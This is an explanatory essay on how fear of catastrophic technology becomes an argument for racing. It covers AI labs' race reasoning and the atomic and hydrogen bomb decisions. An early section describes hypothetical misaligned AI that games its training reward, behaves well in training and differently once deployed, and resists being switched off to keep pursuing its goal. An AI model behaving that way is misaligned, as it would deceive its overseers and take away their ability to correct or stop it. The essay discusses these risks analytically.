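# How claims that a technology could end humanity become arguments for building it faster

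## What is the argument from extinction risk to building faster?

Starting with the atomic bomb, people who warn that a technology could destroy humanity have often argued for building it before anyone else does. They reason that the technology is coming whether or not they take part, so the danger is a reason to get there ahead of someone worse. Fear of a German bomb was such a reason in 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter on the subject to President Roosevelt. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence.

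The people who make this argument are unusually frank about the danger. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger wrote this in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest, but stayed in the job. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. In July, more than 1,000 people, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter warning that AI development could outrun human control, and most of them then went back to work on more powerful AI.

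In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) deny that it is a contradiction for the company to build a technology it considers potentially dangerous. They call it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they argue, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front than to leave that place to others.

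### Superintelligence, alignment and decisive advantage

The bet concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Developers expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) on the way. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The route to superintelligence that most alarms researchers is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own more capable successors, perhaps faster than anyone can check them.

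Alignment means making an AI system act as its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers train modern systems, largely by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing goals into them directly. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this training can go wrong. The system may find an unintended route to the reward. Or it may behave well in training for reasons nobody can see and then behave differently once deployed, since many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in tests. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could ruin people without malice, for instance by using up resources they need. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goal once off.

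This is why people call it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No one knows how likely this is, but Hubinger's estimate is not unusual. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave extinction or something similarly severe a 5 percent chance, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

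A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument is that AGI could do most labour, including scientific labour, so whoever controls it would pull ahead in research, then in wealth, then in weapons. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the jump in military power would have to be too sudden for other states to keep pace and big enough to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would gain such an advantage. If AI capability came in numbered levels, level 30 may well overwhelm level 15 and still give no decisive edge over level 29, in which case a country that arrived a few months early would gain little. Its rivals may also steal the finished system, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think current security at AI companies could not prevent.

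### The five premises

With these terms in hand, the argument has five premises. "We" stands for whichever company or country is making it.

1. The technology is feasible soon.
2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. It matters who is first.
4. We would be better than the alternative.
5. Our joining does not add more danger than it removes.

Therefore we should build it, and try to be first.

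The conclusion depends on every premise, including that superintelligence can be built soon. If it is a century off, there is no race to win today, and a person worried about extinction would do better to spend the time preparing.

The argument for building faster depends on the premise that someone will build the technology whatever we do. Without that premise, the sensible policy toward something that might kill everyone is to leave it alone. The premise implies that we can't prevent the technology by staying out, campaigning for a law, or offering to stop if others stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that whether a rival races depends partly on whether you do. The reasoning is also somewhat circular. If five companies each continue because the other four will, they help create the inevitability they all cite.

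It might also make no difference who is first, as Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) grants. In what the company calls pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than themselves, and such a system must not be developed or deployed. A careful laboratory that built one would then do no better than a careless one.

The argument assumes that we would be better than our competitors. Any number of competitors can believe they are the best, but at most one can be right. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) expects people to be overconfident about which countries and companies are the "good guys", and notes that speeding up one's own side tends to be lucrative and exciting, unlike caution.

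Finally, taking part can itself do harm. A new entrant brings money and talent into the field and gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that it had to manage a trade-off, because research done for safety might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems, while too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers studying obsolete ones. The forum essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* claims that the company's early researchers did significantly speed up AI. A country that seems close to a decisive advantage also gives its enemies a motive for preventive war.

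A small sum makes the dependence between the premises plain. Suppose that a rival who builds the technology first brings on a disaster, of whatever kind, with probability *b*, and that we would do so with the lower probability *a*. If we join, someone certainly builds it. We finish first with probability *q*, and our presence adds *d* to the overall risk by speeding everyone up. If we stay out, someone builds it anyway with probability *p*. Joining lowers the risk only if

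*q·a* + (1 − *q*)·*b* + *d* < *p·b*

Suppose the rival's risk is 20 percent, ours is 10 percent, and we have a one in three chance of finishing first. If the rival is certain to build (*p* = 1), staying out leaves a risk of 20 percent and joining leaves 16.7 percent plus *d*, so the argument holds as long as our joining adds less than 3.3 points. If the chance that someone else builds it is only 80 percent, staying out leaves a risk of 16 percent, and joining is worse even before we count *d*. In this example, the fact that someone else will probably build it doesn't justify joining, even for a builder twice as safe as the rival.

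The calculation leaves out the technology's benefits, and many developers would object to that. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), for example, gives the size of the upside as a reason for society not to stop AGI forever. That may be a good reason, but it is a different argument, which someone could make without believing in extinction risk at all.

### Five forms of the argument

People argue from danger to building in different ways. The rival argument is that we must build the technology first because otherwise an enemy will. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in 2024, writing that in the race with China "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The careful-builder argument is that the technology will be built anyway, so people who take the danger seriously should be at the front. This argument applies even if the competitors are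 only less careful, not enemies. Anthropic's calculated bet is the standard example.

According to the learning argument, people can make the technology safe only by building and studying advanced versions of it. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems near human level, so researchers without such systems could not study those problems.

The overhang argument is that building now, while inputs such as computing power are scarce, avoids a more sudden and dangerous jump later, when someone could apply a large stock of unused chips to a new method all at once. OpenAI's 2023 post gave this as one reason for thinking that the safest course was to reach AGI soon and then progress slowly beyond it. Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized the passage in detail under the heading *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. A later forum essay,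 *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, argues that a ban on large training runs would itself enlarge the overhang, which is a difficulty for advocates of a pause.

Finally, the protection argument is that we need the technology soon to defend against itself or other dangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave an example in September 2026 when he said that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI, although Nolan reports that he also favoured slowing down. This argument often appears alongside the similar learning argument, in which researchers study the advanced AI rather than use it for protection.

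Most of these forms of the argument assume that someone will build the technology anyway. If nobody were going to build it, there would be no need to learn how to control it or to worry about how suddenly it will arrive. The exception is the argument that the technology could protect us against other dangers. Askell and colleagues imagine copies of Claude running experiments to defeat ancient diseases, which would be a reason to build AI even without a rival. But anyone who uses this to argue for speed has to show that the diseases are a worse threat than the AI.

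### Danger from the technology and danger from the holder

The word "risk" in these arguments covers two kinds of danger that call for different responses. Danger from the technology itself, such as an accident or loss of control, can arise whoever builds it. Danger from the holder, such as conquest by a hostile state, depends on who has the technology. OpenAI named both in one sentence in 2023, citing a misaligned superintelligence and "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead."

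Building superintelligence first addresses the danger that someone else will misuse it. If the fear is that a dictatorship will use it to rule the world, a democracy that builds it well ahead of the dictatorship has removed that danger. Being first does not address the risk of losing control of the system. The order in which the racers finish has no effect on whether anyone's alignment methods work, and hurrying leaves less time to find out. A safe first system also doesn't prevent an accident with the second one, unless the winner is able and willing to hold the others back. So a careful builder needs a substantial lead and the will to use that lead for safety work when it could use it to make money.

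Karnofsky groups people by which danger worries them more. Those in the "competition" frame focus on who will develop the technology first and want to speed up the right side, while those in the "caution" frame want everyone to slow down. Each group tends to see the other's remedies as harmful. Which danger is greater depends largely on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the main remaining worry is who controls the technology. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5 percent, and others put it above 95 percent.

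Katzke and Futerman use the distinction to answer the rival argument on its own assumptions. Its advocates assume a system strong enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces. A state that lost control of such a system would face that same strength, so a more powerful system would make losing control worse. Even a state that kept control would have put unprecedented power into a few hands at home, so the danger from the holder would return, this time from inside the state. I find no flaw in this conditional argument, but Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Someone who thinks it very unlikely can accept everything they say about its severity and still want to race.

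Fear of a shared disaster may not slow the racers either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) presents a formal model in which a catastrophe that would strike everyone equally does not affect any racer's decision about when to move, because coming second offers no protection from it.

### Validity, truth and sincerity

People debating this argument tend to mix up whether it is valid, whether its premises are true, and whether those who use it believe it.

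The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Even if joining is less dangerous than staying out, another course could be safer than both. The obvious candidate is a coordinated slowdown, in which competitors agree to develop the technology more slowly and check that the others comply. A defender can make the argument valid by adding the premise that someone will build the technology at full speed regardless of any agreement. The argument then depends heavily on whether that premise is true.

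What rivals intend and what they would accept are questions of fact, and the evidence has to come from outside the argument. It is easy to believe that rivals are racing without checking. Rendall and colleagues (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The argument's other premises need different kinds of evidence, such as engineering forecasts or a company's record of keeping its promises.

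Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions to speed AI up, critics see either hypocrisy or marketing. Neither charge would refute the argument, because an insincere person can make a sound argument, and Hubinger's evident sincerity does not make Anthropic's bet a good one. Sincerity still matters, because anyone who says "we would be better than the alternative" is making a claim about their own future conduct, when the pressure to cut corners will be greatest.

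## How did fear of a German bomb produce the American one?

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Each split releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms, so physicists in several countries soon saw that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and perhaps explode. Many of those who saw it most clearly had recently fled from Hitler. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it for years. Now he was afraid that Germany would build a bomb first, and in the summer of 1939 he went to see Einstein.

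### The case for building, 1939 to 1941

Szilard most likely wrote the letter that Einstein signed on 2 August, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). According to the letter, a chain reaction seemed close, but a bomb was only conceivable. In the passage that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reprints, the imagined weapon travels by boat and destroys a port. As evidence about Germany, Einstein (1939) noted that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a senior German official's son worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments on uranium. The letter asked for funds and for help from industrial laboratories, which was far less than a crash programme.

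This evidence was thin, but German scientists were in fact studying uranium. A research official had gathered a group of them to do so in April 1939, and the army took over the group when war broke out (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*).

Frisch and Peierls (1940) went much further in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. The two refugee physicists in Birmingham explained to the British government how a bomb could work. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of a lighter form, uranium-235. Anyone who separated out enough of it could bring two pieces together and cause an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite. Frisch and Peierls thought a pound or so would be enough.

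Frisch and Peierls had no information that anyone in Germany had had the same idea, but the underlying physics was in print, so they thought a German bomb was "quite conceivable". They argued that no shelter could protect people against it on a large scale, and that the most effective reply would be a threat to answer with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take months even if all went well, so they thought Britain should start at once rather than wait until it knew that Germany had the weapon. They recommended this even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb, which they thought might be unsuitable for British use because it would kill so many civilians.

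This argument justified less than later versions did. A deterrent has to be ready soon after the enemy's weapon, but it doesn't have to come first. If Germany turned out to have no bomb, the argument would not justify using or even finishing the British one. Its weak point was the estimate that a bomb needed only a pound of uranium, which Popp and colleagues call a serious underestimate. The error made a bomb look cheap and a German plant look easy to hide. Frisch and Peierls did suggest that Britain check for a German project by watching for German purchases of uranium and finding out what had become of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separation.

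The government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea. Frisch and Peierls could not sit on it because they were refugees, but they served as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief". They now thought that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, that a plant costing about £5 million could supply three bombs a month, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They had little to report on Germany. It had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which helps a reactor to run, but the committee had come to think this was of little immediate use in war. It added that any capable physicist was likely to hit on the approach the British were taking.

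One of the MAUD report's arguments for building the bomb did not depend on Germany. The committee wrote that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, since no nation would risk "being caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities."

American advisers had already begun to reason this way. In May 1941 Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate in physics, warned in *Report of the Uranium Committee* that the United States must not let an enemy nation be the first to put fission to military use. He was writing for the National Academy of Sciences, and the country was not yet at war. He correctly expected no atomic bombs before 1945, and he wanted the lead in "a struggle which may continue for a decade or more". The MAUD report then gave the Americans specific plans from scientists whom Roosevelt's advisers trusted, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*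 credits it with turning the American effort around. James Conant, a chemist who helped to run wartime research, had wanted to shelve uranium research until after the war. In September 1941 he changed his mind, saying, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward*, 2014). Roosevelt approved the programme on 9 October.

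Conant's sentence is the simplest form of the rival argument, and it would be just as persuasive if the rival were any country other than Germany. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a way to counter a German bomb. Eighteen months later the aim was to be first, and Germany's defeat would not by itself remove that reason for building a bomb.

### What Germany decided and what America built

Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in the first half of 1942. The campaign in Russia was going badly, and an order in December 1941 required researchers to stop any work that would not produce results in time for the war. After a review in February, the army handed the uranium project back to the civilian research council. In June the munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022),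 the reasons included that Speer and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that the armaments industry needed the labour and raw materials elsewhere.

Popp and colleagues go further and argue that Germany had no bomb programme to cancel. The February 1942 review drew on 140 secret reports, but its technical section had nothing on the splitting of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. Nobody in Germany had done the calculation that Frisch and Peierls did in a few days. A reactor running on ordinary uranium also produces a new element, plutonium, which can fuel a bomb and which chemists can separate far more easily than uranium-235. German physicists could work this out from an American paper published in June 1940, but the uranium project did nothing about it. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb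 was beyond Germany's means, but that a determined plutonium programme might have yielded a few bombs if it had begun by about mid-1940.

The historian Mark Walker argues that the German scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues sharply reject this. Their dispute matters little to whether there was a race, because both sides agree that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on its wartime nuclear work and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

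The US Army formally established the Manhattan Project in August 1942, two months after Speer had turned to rockets. The project cost about $2 billion. About $1.2 billion went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where three huge plants separated uranium-235, and $390 million to the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the physicists designed the bombs, cost only about $74 million. The workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. Because people came and went, about 485,000 worked on the project at some point, or about one in every 250 people in the country. Popp and colleagues estimate that the electricity for a single Oak Ridge plant cost about as much as the whole German programme.

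German intelligence apparently knew nothing about Oak Ridge, despite its size. Frisch and Peierls had underestimated how large a plant would have to be, but they were right that an enemy might miss it. The Allies' failure to find a German plant was therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

### What the Allies could find out

Physicists' publications were better evidence of whether Germany was building a bomb. American scientists stopped publishing on fission after June 1940, while German journals carried about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Many were by scientists any German bomb project would have needed, including Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German uranium work, who also edited a book on cosmic rays. Soviet scientists concluded from that book that Germany was not working on a bomb.

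Peierls read the German journals for the British in the first years of the war. He saw signs of some atomic research but no crash programme, which he found reassuring on the whole. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs surveyed about six months of German papers and again found little to alarm them. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never made a systematic study of this kind.

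Peter Watson makes a stronger and contested claim, that the British knew there was no German bomb and failed to tell the Americans. According to *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (Military History Now, 2018), an agent inside the Norwegian heavy-water plant reported in summer 1942 that shipments were going to only two addresses, one of them an academic institute in Berlin. This suggests small-scale research, but others read the same shipments as the most worrying sign of all. When the Americans created a mission to investigate the German bomb in autumn 1943, they had only hints to go on. One hint, according to The New York Review of Books, was the heavy water, because nobody could think of any use for it except a chain reaction.

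Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that until 1944 the Americans believed Germany was significantly ahead of them. The Alsos mission began in Italy, where two physicists thought a German bomb would take at least a decade, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, examined a newly published German paper that seemed to show how far behind its authors were. He warned that their apparent ignorance might be deliberate deception.

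The doubt ended in November 1944, when Alsos reached the university at Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, read captured papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. It had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had never achieved a chain reaction, which put it about where the Americans had been in 1940. Goudsmit, quoted by HistoryNet, was struck by the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise".

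### What happened when the reason disappeared

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project. He had come to Los Alamos with the British team to help build a deterrent against Hitler. In a passage quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had long suspected his presence was not really justified, but stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. His 1985 memoir, reprinted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*, describes a shock that came before the news from Strasbourg. At dinner in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany at the time. Rotblat admits that he may not have the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning.

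When Joseph Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned the bomb, he asked to go home. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He refuted it, but they still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

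Rotblat asked colleagues, then and later, why they had stayed. The reason they gave most often was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority with a social conscience, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. He had left the project and was recalling this forty years later, so he may have judged those who stayed too harshly. His account does fit other evidence of their motives. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat said that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed many people's minds about using the bomb.

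Japan was not part of the original case for the bomb. IEER's *Always the Target* reports Rotblat as saying that scientists never worried that the Japanese would have one. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon, and in focus from Germany to Japan. In Wellerstein's account, scientists such as Szilard supported the project early and opposed it late because its goal had changed, not because they had changed their minds.

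Ending a war sooner can be a serious reason to finish a weapon, but it calls for different evidence than fear of a German bomb did. That fear had justified starting the project before anyone knew whether the threat was real. By 1945 the plants were running and the money was spent, so people who had accepted fear of Germany as a reason to start never had to decide whether they accepted ending the war sooner as a reason to finish. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project had so much momentum that stopping was out of the question.

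The protests that did come, in the summer of 1945, were about the bomb's use. In June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the German refugee James Franck, sent the War Department the Franck Report. It argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race. It proposed first showing the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, answered that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

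In July Szilard collected signatures from about 70 scientists for a petition to President Truman. As Belfield summarizes it, they wanted the bomb used only if Japan had refused to surrender, and they wanted Truman himself to make the decision. They recalled that the project had begun as a defence against the Nazis, and warned that if rival powers held such weapons without control, every nation's cities would be in constant danger of annihilation. Truman never received the petition. Although Germany had already surrendered, neither document asked the government to stop building the bomb.

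### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The fear discussed so far was about what Germany might do with a bomb. The project's leaders also faced a worry that the technology itself could end the world, and they handled it very differently.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the air nearby and cause more fusion, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to consult Compton. Hans Bethe, another of the project's leading theorists, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

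The fire could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than fast-moving electrons radiated the energy away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the two rates in a report known as LA-602, choosing the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. According to the summary reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching the necessary temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and even then a further effect would stop the reaction. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a good experimental basis.

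LA-602 dates from August 1946, so it can't have reassured anyone before the first test in July 1945. The scientists had made earlier calculations, probably along similar lines, and were confident enough to joke about igniting the atmosphere on the night of the test. But the flash lasted far longer than Conant expected, and for a moment he thought it had happened.

Compton is supposed to have set a limit on the risk beyond which he would have stopped the project. The source is weak, a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck that appeared seventeen years after Compton and Oppenheimer met. Before then, the public knew little of these fears. Later writers disagree on what the limit was. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) reports that Compton wanted all work to stop if there was the slightest chance of catastrophe, but it also dates LA-602 to six months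 before the first test, which is wrong by more than a year and a half. The version people usually quote sets the limit at about three chances in a million. LA-602 does not support any such number, since it compares energies and gives no odds.

The story is still plausible in outline, because Oppenheimer did make the journey and the physicists did check whether a bomb could set the air alight. They treated the danger as a possible reason to stop. Nobody in these accounts treats it as a reason to hurry, for instance by arguing that America should test a bomb carefully before the Germans tested one carelessly. That argument would have made no sense, because a German test that set the air alight would kill everyone whether or not the Americans had gone first. Compton had written in 1941 that an enemy must not get fission first, but a year later, if Buck's account is right, he was ready to give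 up the bomb altogether.

The fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere may also have counted against building one in Germany. Belfield lists Heisenberg's inability to rule this out among the reasons Germany decided not to build a bomb. Popp and colleagues explain the decision without this fear, and the shortage of time and materials seems reason enough.

### Was the race a mistake?

Belfield regards the Manhattan Project as the product of a mistake. Neither Germany, Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war, so the Americans were racing alone and had no German bomb to deter. He argues that the project mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world perhaps a decade early. In its peak year it cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, which a government would have found hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union caught up within four years after the war only because its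 spies had penetrated the project. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, the powers might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. Belfield compares this case with the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s, when the Americans were again the only ones racing.

He is right about the German programme. The decade is a guess that depends on what governments would have done after a war in which nobody had built a bomb. The MAUD Committee expected every nation to want such a weapon in peacetime.

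A reader commented on Belfield's essay that this is hindsight. The reader argued that in 1940 a murderous regime might have become the only one with the bomb, and that this outcome was bad enough to justify the project even if it was not the most likely one. Belfield concedes much of this, writing that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they could know beforehand.

The reply seems correct for the years up to 1941. Fission was a German discovery, Germany had some of the world's best physicists and an army office in charge of them, and from 1940 it held the world's only large heavy-water plant. Popp and colleagues firmly dismiss the idea of Hitler's atomic bomb, but still allow that a German plutonium programme begun in mid-1940 had a small chance of success. Belfield advises that in future nobody should join a sprint without high confidence that a rival is already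 sprinting. Frisch and Peierls had anticipated that advice and made a good objection to it, that by the time anyone is sure, it may be too late to start. Under Belfield's rule, Britain and America would have held back in 1940 even if Germany had gone ahead.

The later years are harder to defend. By the end of 1942 the Americans had committed to an enormous project, and finding out whether the Germans had one would have cost very little in comparison. Peierls was already reading the journals. Yet the Alsos mission came only in the autumn of 1943, more than a year after the project's formal start. Better intelligence might not have settled the matter. Oppenheimer was right that the Germans could be bluffing, and no prudent officer would have closed Los Alamos because of a book on cosmic rays. But nobody seems to have decided in advance what evidence would be enough to stop the project, or who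 would act on it. When conclusive evidence arrived, only one man acted on it, and security officers told him to keep his reasons to himself.

Rivals can also be further along than experts think. After the war, American experts put the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb at 1953, Houghton notes, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

Einstein and Rotblat judged their decisions differently. Einstein called his letter to Roosevelt the greatest mistake of his life, according to Hypertextbook. Rotblat was less certain that he had been wrong to join. He wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would not do the same again in a similar situation.

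## When have later warnings led to more building, and when to restraint?

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested one. Within two weeks Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb programme, was calling for a much bigger weapon and an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. "That is the way to stay ahead," he told his fellow commissioners in a memorandum. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, quoted it in The New York Review of Books in 1982.

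The weapon was the hydrogen bomb, which insiders called the Super. It uses the heat of an atomic bomb to fuse light atoms, chiefly deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's power is what a plane or ship can carry. Scientists expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but in 1949 nobody knew how to make one work.

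### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The commission put the question to its panel of outside scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired, and eight of the nine members met on the last weekend of October. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) supports other work on nuclear weapons and recommends producing more bomb material and developing atomic weapons suited to the battlefield. The members thought a concerted national effort had a better than even chance of producing a working Super within five years, but none of them would endorse it. They wrote that a weapon of this size could not be confined to military targets, so using it would take the policy of exterminating civilians much further than the atomic bomb had.

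The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment. In an annex to the report, they wrote that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They acknowledged that the Russians might succeed in building a Super, but argued that American work on one would not deter them. If the Russians ever used it, America could reply about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Their case therefore didn't depend on Russian restraint, because they denied that it mattered much who was first. Conant signed the annex, although in 1941 he had wanted America to be first with the atomic bomb.

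Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and the physicist Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to a proposal that the President invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because no one could be sure a Super worked without testing it, and other countries would probably detect the test. This was realistic, since American instruments had just picked up the Soviet atomic test, using a system that Strauss himself had pressed for, according to the historian David Holloway in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

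The commissioners then voted three to two against building the Super at that time. Their memorandum to Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), made points that should have troubled both supporters and opponents. The Russians knew the basic ideas and could probably build the weapon about as fast as the Americans. But America might be more vulnerable, since a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft into a harbour. By 1956, a Super programme might add little to the area that the United States could destroy with ordinary atomic bombs. Henry Smyth, a physicist in the majority, added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead.

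Even the two dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, recommended that Truman first approach the Soviets secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction. They thought America should build the bomb, and say so publicly, only if that approach failed or looked hopeless.

### The case for building it

Sixteen days later Strauss wrote to Truman on his own behalf and no longer mentioned a secret approach. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the weapon was probably feasible, and that the Russians had the skill to make it, had known the principle for years, and might be well on the way to finishing. He thought "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give it up on moral grounds. He also argued that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise to abstain, and that breaking the promise later in a crisis could look like a declaration of hostile intent.

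Strauss also addressed a danger that did not depend on who had the bomb. The commission had warned Truman that radioactivity from perhaps ten Supers might pollute the whole atmosphere to a dangerous extent. Strauss reported that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds. He concluded that the danger lay in "human behavior" and not in the weapon's physical nature. This made the rival argument consistent, because the only remaining danger came from whoever held the weapon. But he dismissed the physical danger too quickly. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than two and a half times the expected force in a test called Bravo, and its fallout contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

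Edward Teller, the physicist who had worried in 1942 about igniting the atmosphere, was the Super's most determined scientific advocate. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if the bomb was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years, not prevent it. He also thought international control would have a firmer basis once people knew the full extent of what they had to control, which was an early form of the learning argument. In the autumn of 1949 Teller and two other physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, took their campaign to the Pentagon. Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, sent the President a 5,000-word brief.

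The opponents did much less. They had accepted strict secrecy, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side.

### Truman's question

Truman asked three officials to advise him: Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman and an opponent of the Super. But Johnson also sent him a paper directly from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and that paper persuaded him. The chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when America did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. By 19 January Truman thought their argument made good sense.

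The three advisers met Truman for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to Bundy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. This version comes from Acheson's assistant, who probably heard it from Acheson. Oxford University Press quotes Truman more bluntly, as saying "What the hell are we waiting for?", and says that he had already decided. In the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public only that the commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly approved an all-out programme.

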